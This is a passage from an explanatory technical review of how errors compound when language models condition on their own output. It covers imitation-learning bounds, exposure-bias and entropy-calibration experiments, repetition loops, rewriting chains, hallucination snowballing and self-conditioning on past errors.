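Errors compound less in many tasks because mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues measure this with μ, the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner can also ask the expert about situations its own actions have led to, the bound falls to about μTε. With μ = 2, the bound in the earlier example is 0.2, far closer to 0.1 than to 10. μ is small for a misspelled word and large for deleting the user's only copy of a file.

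*Why Exposure Bias Matters* applies the older bound to language. It uses KL divergence as the cost of each token, places the total between εT and εT², and reports near-quadratic growth in GPT-2, an early language model. The theoretical basis for this is shaky, because the original argument assumes that costs never exceed one unit a step and that ε is at least as large as the chance of a wrong action. KL divergence has no upper limit, and for small mismatches it can be much smaller than the difference in probability, as in the "but" example, where 0.01 nats corresponds to seven percentage points. The lower limit is also uncertain, since a model could in principle fit people's choices better after its own simple text than after theirs. The measured growth is therefore an empirical result without firm support from the theory.

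### Training on whole sequences with log loss

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes ε as given. Foster and colleagues ask how much error remains after a learner has trained on n complete demonstrations with log loss, the negative log probability that language models also train on. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

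8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate models. The length T does not appear. If the logarithm is 50 and there are 100,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 0.4% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof avoids the extra factor of T by looking at whole runs. The learner and the expert pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whether one follows the learner's path or the expert's. The unfamiliar situations that the learner reaches after a disagreement don't increase this probability. A disagreement and everything that follows from it can reduce the total reward by at most R.

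This is consistent with the earlier example, where a 10% chance of disagreement and a payoff range of 100 gave a loss of 10. With more demonstrations, log-loss training reduces that 10% at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the run.

The guarantee requires one of the candidate models to match the expert exactly, which is known as realizability. The learner must also use the same weights at every step, as a language model does. With separate weights for each step, the shortfall is multiplied by another factor of T. Finally, R must stay fixed as T grows. If every step earns its own payoff, R grows with T, and the shortfall grows linearly with T rather than quadratically.

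People are also inconsistent experts, since two of them may answer the same question differently. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues' bound shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The bound still doesn't depend on T if there is a single overall reward. If every step has its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², unless both the good and bad effects of mistakes are recoverable.

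Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They varied the length of a run from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and found no significant increase in the shortfall. Longer runs even helped in the game, possibly because each one supplied more training data.

In the test closest to language, a small language model had to complete strings of brackets by closing them in the right order, and a second model with the same architecture learned to copy it. Unlike in the other tests, the copy's shortfall grew with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex model that longer strings require, and a measure based on the size of the first model's weights did rise with length. Their explanation is plausible, but the measure is indirect, so this test gives the weakest support for the claim that errors don't depend on length.

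### When none of the available models fits

Realizability is the condition that language models are most likely to violate. Rohatgi and colleagues give two reasons. A model of limited capacity may be unable to represent something as complex as all the text on the internet, and developers often train small models to imitate larger ones. A violation of realizability is called misspecification.

Rohatgi and colleagues compare distributions over whole texts using the squared Hellinger distance. This is calculated by squaring the difference between the square roots of each text's probabilities under the two distributions, then adding up the results for every possible text. The distance ranges from zero for identical distributions to two for distributions that never produce the same text.

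Log-loss training can pick a poor model even when a good one is available and there is unlimited data. For sequences of length T, if the best candidate's squared distance from the target is ε², the chosen model's squared distance may be of the order of ε²T.

An invented example with two candidate models shows how this can happen. Model A matches people exactly on 999 of every 1,000 prompts. On the remaining prompt, it gives each token people write about 1/22,000 of the probability it should, a penalty of 10 nats per token. Model B is slightly wrong on every prompt, like the model that uses "but" too often.

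| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per token | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| KL divergence over 1,000 tokens | 10 | 9 |
| Squared Hellinger distance, 10 tokens | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Squared Hellinger distance, 1,000 tokens | 0.002 | 1.8 |

B has lower log loss at every length because its divergence per token is lower. A is better by Hellinger distance, and its advantage grows as the texts get longer, because A fails on only one prompt in a thousand while B's small differences accumulate in every text.

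Xu and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion by measuring the error in KL divergence from start to finish. By that measure B is the better model, so training selected the right one. They prove that log-loss training gets within a constant factor of the best available model at any length, provided the models never assign too little probability to human tokens. They call the growth that Rohatgi and colleagues found a "metric-induced artifact".

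The two results are compatible, but it's easy to read too much into the more reassuring one, because the error can grow with length even when the factor is constant. For example, if the best available model has a divergence of 0.009 nats per token, its divergence over 1,000 tokens is 9 nats. Xu and colleagues also prove that the error due to limited training data grows in proportion to length, although more data reduces it.

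The more relevant measure depends on what people care about. Someone with a single question has a 99.9% chance of a perfect answer from A, while a developer who fears rare but total failures may prefer B. B's large Hellinger distance may be harmless if it only reflects overuse of the word "but". A small distance guarantees good results under any bounded scoring of texts, but a large one only shows that some scoring could reveal a difference.

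Rohatgi and colleagues also examine a training method that compares the probabilities of whole sequences. It avoids the growth with length but requires too much computation to be practical. They prove that, in the worst case, methods that add up separate losses for each token must multiply the best possible error by a factor on the order of T, the number of tokens. The proof uses models with separate components for each step and a best possible error of 2^−T. At 20 tokens that is about one in a million, so the error stays very small even after it is multiplied. They acknowledge this limitation and leave finding a stronger example as an open question.

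### Text compared with video

Compounding is much easier to see in generated video. *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models*, a blog post by a researcher in visual generation, describes how frames blur, become oversaturated and finally collapse as a model keeps extending its own output. According to the post, one well-known type of video model trains on clips of about five seconds and usually breaks down after about a dozen seconds.

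The post gives two reasons why text degrades less than video. The first is that text consists of discrete tokens, so the model's output is a valid token even when its probabilities are slightly off. In the "but" example, a model and a person drawing from their distributions with the same random numbers would choose the same word 93% of the time, and in those cases the context would contain no trace of the mismatch. By contrast, a slight error in the brightness of a video frame stays in the frame, and the model generates the next frame from it.

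Discreteness can't be the whole explanation. A single changed token may have a large effect, as when a "not" is dropped. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* also reports considerable exposure bias in audio models, which produce discrete tokens too.

The second reason is the breadth of the training data. Language models have been trained on so much odd and broken text that they can often continue even gibberish fairly coherently. The researcher noticed that video errors accumulated less when the prompt was common in the training data, such as a walk through a city, and reports that large commercial models delay the collapse considerably. These are an experienced practitioner's impressions and aren't backed by measurements, but they suggest that scale and familiarity matter as well as the type of output.

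With continuous outputs, errors can also grow exponentially, which is faster than the quadratic bound. If each step multiplies the error by 1.1, an initial error of 0.0001 grows to about 1.4 after 100 steps. Errors also multiply when a person balances a pole, so the person must keep correcting them. The theorem about whole runs guarantees little here, because a learner that outputs 0.731 where the expert outputs 0.730 has already disagreed. Exponential growth isn't inevitable, though. The simulated walking figure also had continuous actions, and its shortfall stayed roughly level.

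### Which conditions a chat meets

A chat with a person satisfies some of the assumptions behind these results and violates others.

| Assumption | In a chat |
|---|---|
| Discrete outputs | Yes |
| The same weights at every step | Yes |
| Training with log loss | In pretraining, but often not in later stages |
| An available model that fits exactly | Unlikely, and nobody can check |
| An expert who always gives the same answer | No, people vary |
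| A single payoff for the whole run | If only the final result counts |
| Recoverable mistakes | Often, if the user notices them |
| The same environment in training and in use | No |

Whether the possible loss grows with the length of a chat depends on what the user needs. If only the final version of a program matters, the total payoff stays bounded however long the chat gets. For someone learning French from a chatbot, every wrong explanation matters, so the possible loss grows with the number of turns.

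How severe the mismatch becomes depends on whether the conversation can recover from an error. If the user in the Paris conversation notices the misunderstanding and corrects it, they may lose only one turn, whereas in the quadratic worst case the error spoils every later reply.

The favourable theory applies least well to the last row. Foster and colleagues allow the learner's surroundings to react to its actions, so a user who answers back could count as part of those surroundings. But their guarantee assumes that the learner trained on complete runs in the same surroundings where it later works. For a chatbot, this would require demonstrations of an expert talking to the same kinds of users, who respond in the same ways. Pretraining text mostly records people writing to other people, and users may phrase things differently for a machine. They may also change their wording, facts or aims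 partway through a conversation. Log-loss training on any amount of pretraining text gives no guarantee about these new situations.

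## What happens when a model reads its own text

Pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will predict well in unfamiliar contexts, and a context filled with its own writing may be unfamiliar. Researchers can test this by letting a model write without a user and checking whether its predictions get worse as its own text fills more of the context.

### Two measurements of exposure bias

For years, researchers designed training methods to reduce exposure bias but hardly measured the harm it did. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured that harm by giving a model either a human-written passage or one it had written itself, then comparing the continuations. If exposure bias harms generation, the continuations should be clearly better after human text, and the gap should grow with the length of the passage.

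Their main model was a Transformer-XL, an early language model for long texts, which they trained on Wikipedia. Having the model continue human passages instead of its own improved automatic scores for quality and variety by about 1% at most. The improvement was no larger after 60 words than after 20, and tests with up to 100 words gave similar results. Crowd workers who rated the continuations from zero to five also saw little difference in quality. After 60 words, the average was 3.61 with human passages and 3.59 with the model's own. Ratings of how well the continuation fitted the passage differed by about 3%, partly because the model's passages themselves made less sense.

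He and colleagues then damaged the context by shuffling the words of a human passage. The model scored 6% to 10% higher with the passage in its proper order than with the shuffled version. But the gap shrank if the model wrote some more text before the part that was scored. They call this self-recovery and suspect that it keeps errors from building up. A likely reason for the recovery is that the new text is orderly and becomes the most recent part of the context.

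*Why Exposure Bias Matters* reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. In its experiment, the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 continued 50-token openings from Wikipedia to a total length of up to 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia stood in for the human writer. The researchers measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on both human text and GPT-2's own. The total divergence was 39% higher than it would have been if errors had not accumulated when GPT-2 sampled from its full distribution, and 61% higher when it always chose the most probable token.

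This excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so the paper describes the total as near-quadratic. That term fits the shape of the curve but overstates the damage. Over 500 tokens, the quadratic worst case would be 500 times the total without accumulation, but for most ways of choosing tokens the measured total was 1.4 to 1.7 times that baseline.

### Why the results differ

| | He and colleagues | *Why Exposure Bias Matters* |
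|---|---|---|
| Main model | Transformer-XL, trained on Wikipedia | GPT-2, trained on web pages |
| Stand-in for people | Wikipedia text, or a larger model | GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia |
| Length | Passages of 20 to 100 words | Texts of up to 512 tokens |
| Measure | Text scores, ratings, bounded distances | KL divergence |
| Loss from own text | About 1% to 3%, no growth | 25% to 70%, growing with length |

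Length explains part of the gap. If GPT-2's excess under plain sampling rose in a straight line to 39% over 500 tokens, the excess at the 60th token would be about 9%. That is still more than He and colleagues found, but much closer to their figures than to 39%.

The measures also respond to different faults. One of the distances He and colleagues used is total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. For the model that writes "but" 57% of the time instead of 50%, the total variation is 0.07 and the KL divergence is about 0.01 nats. If people use a token once in a thousand times and a model uses it once in a million, the total variation is only 0.001, but the KL divergence is about 0.006 nats. The first fault is therefore 70 times as large as the second in total variation, but less than twice as large in KL divergence. If GPT-2 increasingly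 neglected rare tokens as it wrote, KL divergence would rise noticeably while total variation would hardly change.

The choice of stand-in may matter most. He et al. trained and tested their models on the same kind of text. GPT-2, by contrast, had learned from the web at large, so it may have drifted towards the style of other web pages as it got further from the Wikipedia opening, while its copy kept predicting encyclopedic text. Some of the measured error could therefore come from the change of genre. This is a guess, since neither experiment separates the two effects. But the GPT-2 experiment is closer to a chatbot's situation than He et al.'s is, because a chatbot also works on text that differs from its training data.

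Neither measure shows whether a model writes well. As He and colleagues point out, a model that ignores its context altogether would pass their test. They also tested ScratchGAN, a model trained without teacher forcing. It did slightly better after its own text than after human text, but still wrote worse than ordinary models. The KL measure has a similar weakness, because two models can make similar predictions about what comes next even after nonsense.

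A more direct experiment would remove the feedback and change nothing else. According to its abstract, a study by Claudio Irrgang did this with small bilingual models that write one character at a time. Without feedback, differences between predictions stopped accumulating, and the text mostly stayed in the pattern it had started in. When feedback was restored, the text typically switched patterns three times. The result without feedback is close to inevitable, since a model that never reads its output has nothing to carry forward. The experiment supports the claim that feedback is necessary for accumulation, but it can't show how much harm feedback does in a large model.

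### Comparing entropy with log loss

Entropy calibration is a way to check long texts without a stand-in for the human writer. It compares two averages for the same model:

1. The model writes many texts, and at each position the researchers calculate the entropy of its next-token probabilities.
2. The same model reads human texts, and at each position they calculate its log loss on the token the person wrote.

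The model is calibrated if its entropy equals its log loss, meaning that it is as uncertain as it should be given how well it predicts human text. In the Paris example, the model's entropy is 0.47 bits but its log loss is 1.74 bits, so it is overconfident. Models with too little entropy tend to repeat themselves, and models with too much become incoherent.

A model's log loss on human text stays about level or falls slightly from the beginning of a text to the end. If the model had learned the human distribution exactly, its own texts would be statistically the same as human ones, and its entropy would stay level too. When entropy starts close to the log loss and then rises above it, the model's own text must have changed its predictions.

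In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found this rise in entropy in every model they tested. They express entropy as the effective number of plausible next words, which is e raised to the entropy in nats. For GPT-2, the number was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 in its own long texts, which means entropy rose from 3.17 to 4.11 nats. For another transformer, the number rose much less, from 28.1 to 34.7.

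Calibration is only a minimum requirement. A model that gives every token the same probability is perfectly calibrated, because its entropy and its log loss both equal the logarithm of the vocabulary's size. The test is useful for models that already predict human text well, because a growing gap between their entropy and log loss is hard to explain without feedback.

### How large the gap could become

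Braverman and colleagues also prove how far entropy can move in the worst case. Let ε be the model's average KL divergence from human text per token, M the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and T the length of the text. The average entropy per token then differs from the log loss by at most

√(2ε(T+1)) · (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T)

By the chain rule, a text of T tokens has a total divergence of εT. Given that total, Pinsker's inequality limits how much the average of any bounded quantity can differ between the two distributions. The quantity here, the negative log probability of the whole text, has no upper limit if the model gives some texts zero probability, so the proof mixes in a small share ε of purely random text. The mixing adds about ε to the total divergence, which is why the bound contains T+1. Dividing by T gives the bound per token.

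The bound grows with the square root of length, but its constants make it nearly useless for real texts. With ε = 0.01 nats and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound at 1,000 tokens is about 48 nats, although entropy can never exceed ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. At 10 tokens it allows a gap of 5.3 nats, and from about 50 tokens on it rules out no possible gap.

Later work sometimes quotes a stronger version of this result. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) gives the possible deviation at step t as ε + √(εt), which omits the factor for vocabulary size and applies to a single step instead of the average over a text. The original theorem doesn't establish this version, which gives a seemingly informative 3.2 nats at 1,000 tokens with the same ε.

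The bound is weak, but it reflects a real possibility. The model that produces a nonsense token 1% of the time has a divergence of only 0.01 nats per token. If one nonsense token ruins everything after it, 63% of the model's texts are ruined by token 100, and each ruined text can be several nats more uncertain per token than a normal one. A small error per token can therefore lead to a very large rise in entropy. Whether real models behave this way has to be measured.

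### Entropy in larger models

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on 19 base models, which have been pretrained but haven't had the further training that makes a chatbot. The models came from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had between 0.4 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers averaged their measurements over 5,000 examples for each model and type of text.

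As texts got longer, log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of the models' own texts rose. For articles and stories, entropy rose about as fast in the largest models as in the smallest, but for code it rose more slowly in larger models.

A scaling exponent describes how the gap between entropy and log loss changes with model size. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the exponent was about −0.13 for both kinds of prose and −0.35 for code. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces the gap by about 26% for prose and 55% for code. To halve the gap, a model must be about 200 times larger for prose and about seven times larger for code. In the older families, size made almost no difference for prose.

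The same averages could arise if every text became slightly more uncertain, or if a growing minority, say one in ten, collapsed into gibberish while the others remained fine. The difference would matter a great deal to users. Examples from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model show that some texts do collapse. Passages with moderate entropy, around 2.5 nats per token, read like ordinary though inaccurate encyclopedia prose. One with 7.6 nats per token is a string of symbols and fragments of web addresses. At the low-entropy extreme are a numbered list of tropical storms and text that appears to come straight from the training data.

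### Derailment by rare tokens

Cao and colleagues explain the weak effect of size with a toy model, which is trained on m tokens and counts how often each occurs. The model generates text normally as long as every token in its context occurred at least twice in training. Once it produces a token that occurred only once, it generates text with much higher entropy from then on.

Let q be the chance of producing such a rare token at each step, H₀ the normal entropy and C the extra entropy after derailment. The expected entropy at step t is

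H(t) = H₀ + (1 − (1 − q)^t) · C

For short texts this is close to H₀ + qtC, which grows linearly with t, so the extra entropy summed over the whole text grows with the square of its length, as in the worst case for imitation learning. In longer texts the growth slows. With q = 0.0001 and C = 4 nats, the extra entropy is 0.4 nats at 1,000 tokens and 2.5 nats at 10,000, and it can never exceed 4. It levels off near that limit because nearly every text has derailed by then.

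More training data makes q smaller, by an amount that depends on how common rare tokens are. In many kinds of text, the frequency of a token falls with its rank roughly as 1/rank^α. The chance of producing a token seen only once is then proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. If α is 1.5, ten times as much data reduces this chance by just over half. If α is close to 1, which is typical of prose, the chance hardly falls, because more data also brings in new rare tokens.

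| Type of text | α | Predicted exponent | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The prediction is right that code improves faster with size than prose does. But the predicted gap for Wikipedia grows slightly with scale, while the newer models' gap shrinks. The formula doesn't strictly apply to Wikipedia, because with an unlimited vocabulary it needs α to be above one. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that three types of text are too few to confirm a general law. They suspect that the newer models do better because developers now finish pretraining on cleaner, less varied text, but most of the companies haven't published the details.

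The simple model also leaves out recovery, which is hard to reconcile with the self-recovery that He and colleagues observed. With a 1% chance of recovery at each step, the extra entropy would level off at 0.04 nats within a few hundred tokens, for the same reason as in Miranda's chain with recovery. The measured curves kept rising over 1,024 tokens, so recovery in these base models is probably slower than 1% per step, or some texts never recover. Cao and colleagues didn't follow individual texts to determine which explanation is right.

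### Truncated sampling and instruction tuning

These experiments sample from a base model's full distribution, which almost nobody does in practice. Developers adjust the distribution so that the model rarely or never produces unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Lowering the temperature τ is gentler. It raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results. At τ = 0.8, a token that was 10,000 times less likely than the most probable token becomes 100,000 times less likely. In the simple model of derailment, all three methods reduce q directly.

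Truncation makes a model's text less varied. Human writers sometimes use unlikely words, so a truncated model gives some human text too little probability, or none, and its log loss rises. Cao and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 and found that lower ones reduced entropy and raised log loss. The temperature that balanced the two was similar for small and large models, which fits the finding that both sizes accumulate error at a similar rate.

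Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had a similar effect in most of the families. The largest tuned Qwen models ended up with too little entropy, so a chatbot built on one would be more likely to become repetitive or predictable than incoherent. In the Llama 3 family, however, instruction tuning made the gap larger. Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in how the software split text into tokens. Until someone repeats the test, the evidence on tuned models is mixed.

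The trade-off between stability and variety may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could restore calibration without raising log loss. The procedure predicts how uncertain the rest of the text would become after each possible token, then uses those predictions to adjust the token probabilities. It isn't practical, because it would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

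The entropy results are limited evidence about chat. The clearest ones come from base models generating about 1,000 tokens, with no truncation and no user. A long chat can be many times that length, so errors might accumulate for longer, but it also includes text from the user, which might repeatedly correct the drift. The experiments show that feedback from a model's own text is measurable and that, for prose, building larger models does little to remove it, but they can't be used to estimate how fast a chatbot drifts.

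### Repetition loops

Truncation can go too far. Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, eliminates rare tokens but produces a different failure, repetition. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, GPT-2 continued an article about a naval blockade by writing that "the British and the Americans" had broken it on 23 December, then kept repeating that sentence.

| How GPT-2 chose tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences | Different tokens used |
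|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 61% | 90% | 7,833 |
| Beam search | 70% | 81% | 10,966 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 49% | 22% | 22,582 |
| Full distribution | 39% | 19% | 23,729 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 17% | 26,251 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% | 25,225 |
| Human text | – | 3% | 28,739 |

Beam search keeps several candidate texts at once and returns the one with the highest total probability. Like greedy decoding, it uses no random draws.

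The usual explanation for such loops is that repetition in training text predicts more repetition. In lists, refrains and legal boilerplate, a phrase that has appeared three times is quite likely to appear a fourth. Each time a model that has learned this pattern writes a phrase, it becomes more likely to write it again.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has just repeated a sentence and has a 20% chance of moving on before each further repeat. If that chance stays at 20%, the model has only an 11% chance of still repeating itself after ten rounds. But if every repeat halves the chance of moving on, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, the model has a 65% chance of never leaving the loop. It can stay stuck forever because the chances of escape shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Falling error rates can keep a long answer correct for the same reason.

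At first, a loop like this behaves as if the gain were above one, because each repeat makes the deviation stronger. The growth stops when another repeat is practically certain, and the text then keeps repeating. Under greedy decoding, a 51% probability of another repeat has the same effect as 100%, because the model always picks the most likely option. Random sampling gives the model a chance to leave the loop at each repeat, which fits the sharp drop in repetition in the table.

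*Why Exposure Bias Matters* takes the table as evidence that accumulated error causes repetition. Error and repetition broadly rise and fall together, but beam search has the highest error and less repetition than greedy decoding. Repetition could also cause the error. Once GPT-2 is stuck in a loop, its Wikipedia-trained copy may give further repetition a lower probability than GPT-2 does, and the repetition would then increase the divergence between them.

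The table also seems to contradict the work on entropy. Raising the temperature to 1.2 gave the lowest excess error, although a higher temperature makes rare tokens more common and should therefore derail more texts. Excess error compares two models' predictions in the contexts that GPT-2 reaches and doesn't measure whether the text is true or sensible. The sample at temperature 1.2 avoids the loop but contains invented history, such as General Grant's arrest at the "Battle of Camp Amish".

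### Rewriting and translating the same text

In ordinary generation, the earlier text stays in the context. People also use language models to rewrite a text repeatedly, giving the model only the latest version each time. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to the text in this process.

In one study, four models, including GPT-4o-mini, rephrased the opening sentences of 150 book texts, 150 film scripts and 150 news articles, each 50 times in succession. With greedy decoding, most chains soon settled on one sentence or began to alternate between a few versions. Given the script-like opening "We begin with a prologue," a Qwen model alternated indefinitely between "begin" and "start." A Llama model wrote "The story commences with a prologue" and then alternated between that and "The narrative begins with a prologue."

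The loops occur because, when each version depends only on the one before and the model makes no random choices, the first exact repeat forces the chain into a cycle. With random sampling, a repeat no longer forces a cycle, and the chains kept producing new sentences for much longer. Longer opening sentences generally led to more distinct versions, although the link was weak for some models and absent for some scripts. Alternating between two prompts or two models added variety but didn't prevent sentences from recurring. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote whole paragraphs, exact repeats of earlier paragraphs were uncommon, but individual sentences still recurred.

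Wording that has stopped changing may still have lost some of the original meaning. The Llama model's first rewrite removed the word "we", and with it the sense that a narrator or screenwriter is addressing an audience. The new sentence contains no sign of the missing word, so the model had no basis for restoring it in later rewrites. Here the loss happened in one step and then stopped, but with random sampling, losses can continue. If each rewrite preserved 98% of the remaining details in a report, and none came back, only about 36% would survive 50 rewrites, even though each version would look very close to the last.

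Geng and colleagues also cite a general result that limits one kind of compounding. Suppose the same model rewrites two different collections of sentences, X and Y, and P describes how it turns one sentence into another. Then

KL(XP ‖ YP) ≤ KL(X ‖ Y)

Rewriting can make the two collections harder to tell apart but never easier, so by this measure the model can't magnify a small difference in the starting text. The model can still move both collections away from what a careful human editor would have written, because the editor would apply a different P. Chains also don't always end up in the same place, since two sentences can settle into separate cycles.

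Repeated translation appears to distort text more than repeated rewriting does. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) passed text through chains of translations and found that distortion accumulated. The amount depended on the languages and the complexity of the chain, and careful prompting reduced it. They regard some degradation as inevitable. This is compatible with the rewriting results, since wording can settle after the meaning has already changed, and Geng and colleagues saw both settling and continued change when they tested translation themselves.

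A chat differs from these chains because the user's original words normally remain in the context, so the model can still find a detail that a reply dropped. This protection may depend on how much of the history the system keeps. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) compared loops that replaced the old text, added to it or arranged it as a dialogue. The loops often settled into recognisable patterns within 30 steps. In the loops that added to the old text, whether an injected passage permanently changed the loop's direction depended on the rule for what stayed in memory.

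## How past errors in a conversation cause new ones

A model's own text can change its later predictions even if that text contains no mistakes. A mistake in the context may also make further mistakes more likely. An early sign of this was that some models gave a wrong answer and then invented facts to support it.

### Snowballing hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through them step by step. The questions were whether a number was prime, whether a US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and explained afterwards.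 For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685.

In a new session, Zhang and colleagues then asked each model about its own false claims. GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT rejected 67%. They use the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where a model commits to an answer too early and then has to give an explanation that fits it.

The prime numbers are the weakest part of this evidence. Every number in the set was prime, so a tendency to answer "No" would alone produce both the wrong answer and the later rejection of the false factor. That tendency can't explain the results on the other two sets, where the wrong answer was "Yes" and the later rejection was "No".

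Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models write out their reasoning before answering. Errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on the prime questions and 30% on the flight questions. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. *MM-Snowball* (2026) extends the idea to six-turn dialogues about images, because dialogues of fewer than three turns had too little history for false claims to build up.

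A later experiment replaced the model's wrong answers with right ones in whole conversations to see what would change. Zhang and colleagues had not done this.

### A running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In the main test, the user supplies one word per turn. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total, without showing its working.

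Suppose "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31. If the user sends "alarm" and then "coach", the correct replies are the running totals, 88 and 57. The researchers measure task accuracy, which requires every turn so far to be right, and turn accuracy, which requires only that the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong.

| Reply to "alarm" | Reply to "coach" | Second turn | Whole task |
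|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 57 | Correct | Correct |
| 88 | 47 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 78 | 47 | Correct | Wrong |
| 78 | 57 | Wrong | Wrong |

In the third row, the model inherits an error of 10 but makes no new one. Separating inherited errors from new ones keeps a single early slip from making every later turn look like a failure. The rule has a drawback, though. In the last row, the model ends with the right total, but the rule counts this repair as an error because the change from 78 to 57 is wrong.

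All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. By LeCun's formula, a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same drop, but accuracy per turn declined as the conversation went on.

Sinha and colleagues found that the models stayed nearly perfectly accurate over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when the models had to keep a running total of numbers that the user supplied directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

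### Rewriting the history

The decline has two possible causes. Models often do worse with longer contexts, whatever the contexts contain. By turn 100, the context also contains many of the model's own mistakes, which may lead to new ones. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. They compared accuracy at the same turn to keep the conversation length constant.

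In a hypothetical example, a model scores 98% on the first turn. At turn 100, it scores 90% if all its earlier replies were correct and 60% if half of them were wrong. The longer conversation lowers the score by 8 points, and the errors lower it by another 30.

In the experiment, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models lost some accuracy by turn 100 even with an error-free history, and lost more as the share of errors rose. Length had less effect on larger models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and found that making models larger did not reduce it.

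One suggested explanation is that past errors cause new ones in the same way that in-context learning works. A prompt with three correct examples helps a model because the model continues the pattern. A history of wrong totals also sets a pattern, and the most likely continuation may be another wrong total. The experiment shows that errors in the history do harm, but it doesn't establish this mechanism.

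The planted errors also differ from natural ones. A model's real mistakes may cluster on certain sums or follow from one another, and a conversation with half its replies wrong might never occur unless someone planted the errors. The test therefore measures how a model responds to errors in its history but doesn't estimate how many it would encounter in use.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found that errors can cause later ones within a single long answer. They had the model replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G. The right answer at each position doesn't depend on earlier answers, so the researchers could change those without changing what should come next. Adding errors earlier in the answer made the next item less likely to be correct, and fixing errors had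 a smaller, opposite effect. The accuracy of the whole answer so far had about twice the effect of the accuracy of the last ten items.

Length also reduced performance independently of past errors, but this effect soon levelled off, with 95% of the eventual loss occurring within about 67 items. Amit and colleagues estimated the effect of length statistically, without manipulating it, so this result is less certain than the one about errors.

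### Errors that persist without multiplying

A mistake can also stay in a conversation without causing new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. It also had to recognise codes it had seen before.

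The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one count in the history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still off by 10 when he checked 16 to 20 steps later. These later turns would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' rule, because each count rose by one. When a reminder of the true count preceded every message, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

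In the loop formula, the wrong count has a gain of exactly one, so the error stays the same size. Serval sees no contradiction with the running-sum experiment, because adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding it.

Other parts of the ledger task did get worse. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. But the later records included repeats from much further back, and the list of codes to remember kept growing, so earlier mistakes may not be the cause. Irrelevant text before each record also made the count fail in all 20 runs. Researchers therefore can't identify self-conditioning from a rising error rate unless they also control what is in the history.

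### How far the error rate can rise

Whether self-conditioning levels off or keeps getting stronger depends partly on whether the model responds to the proportion of errors in its history or to the total number.

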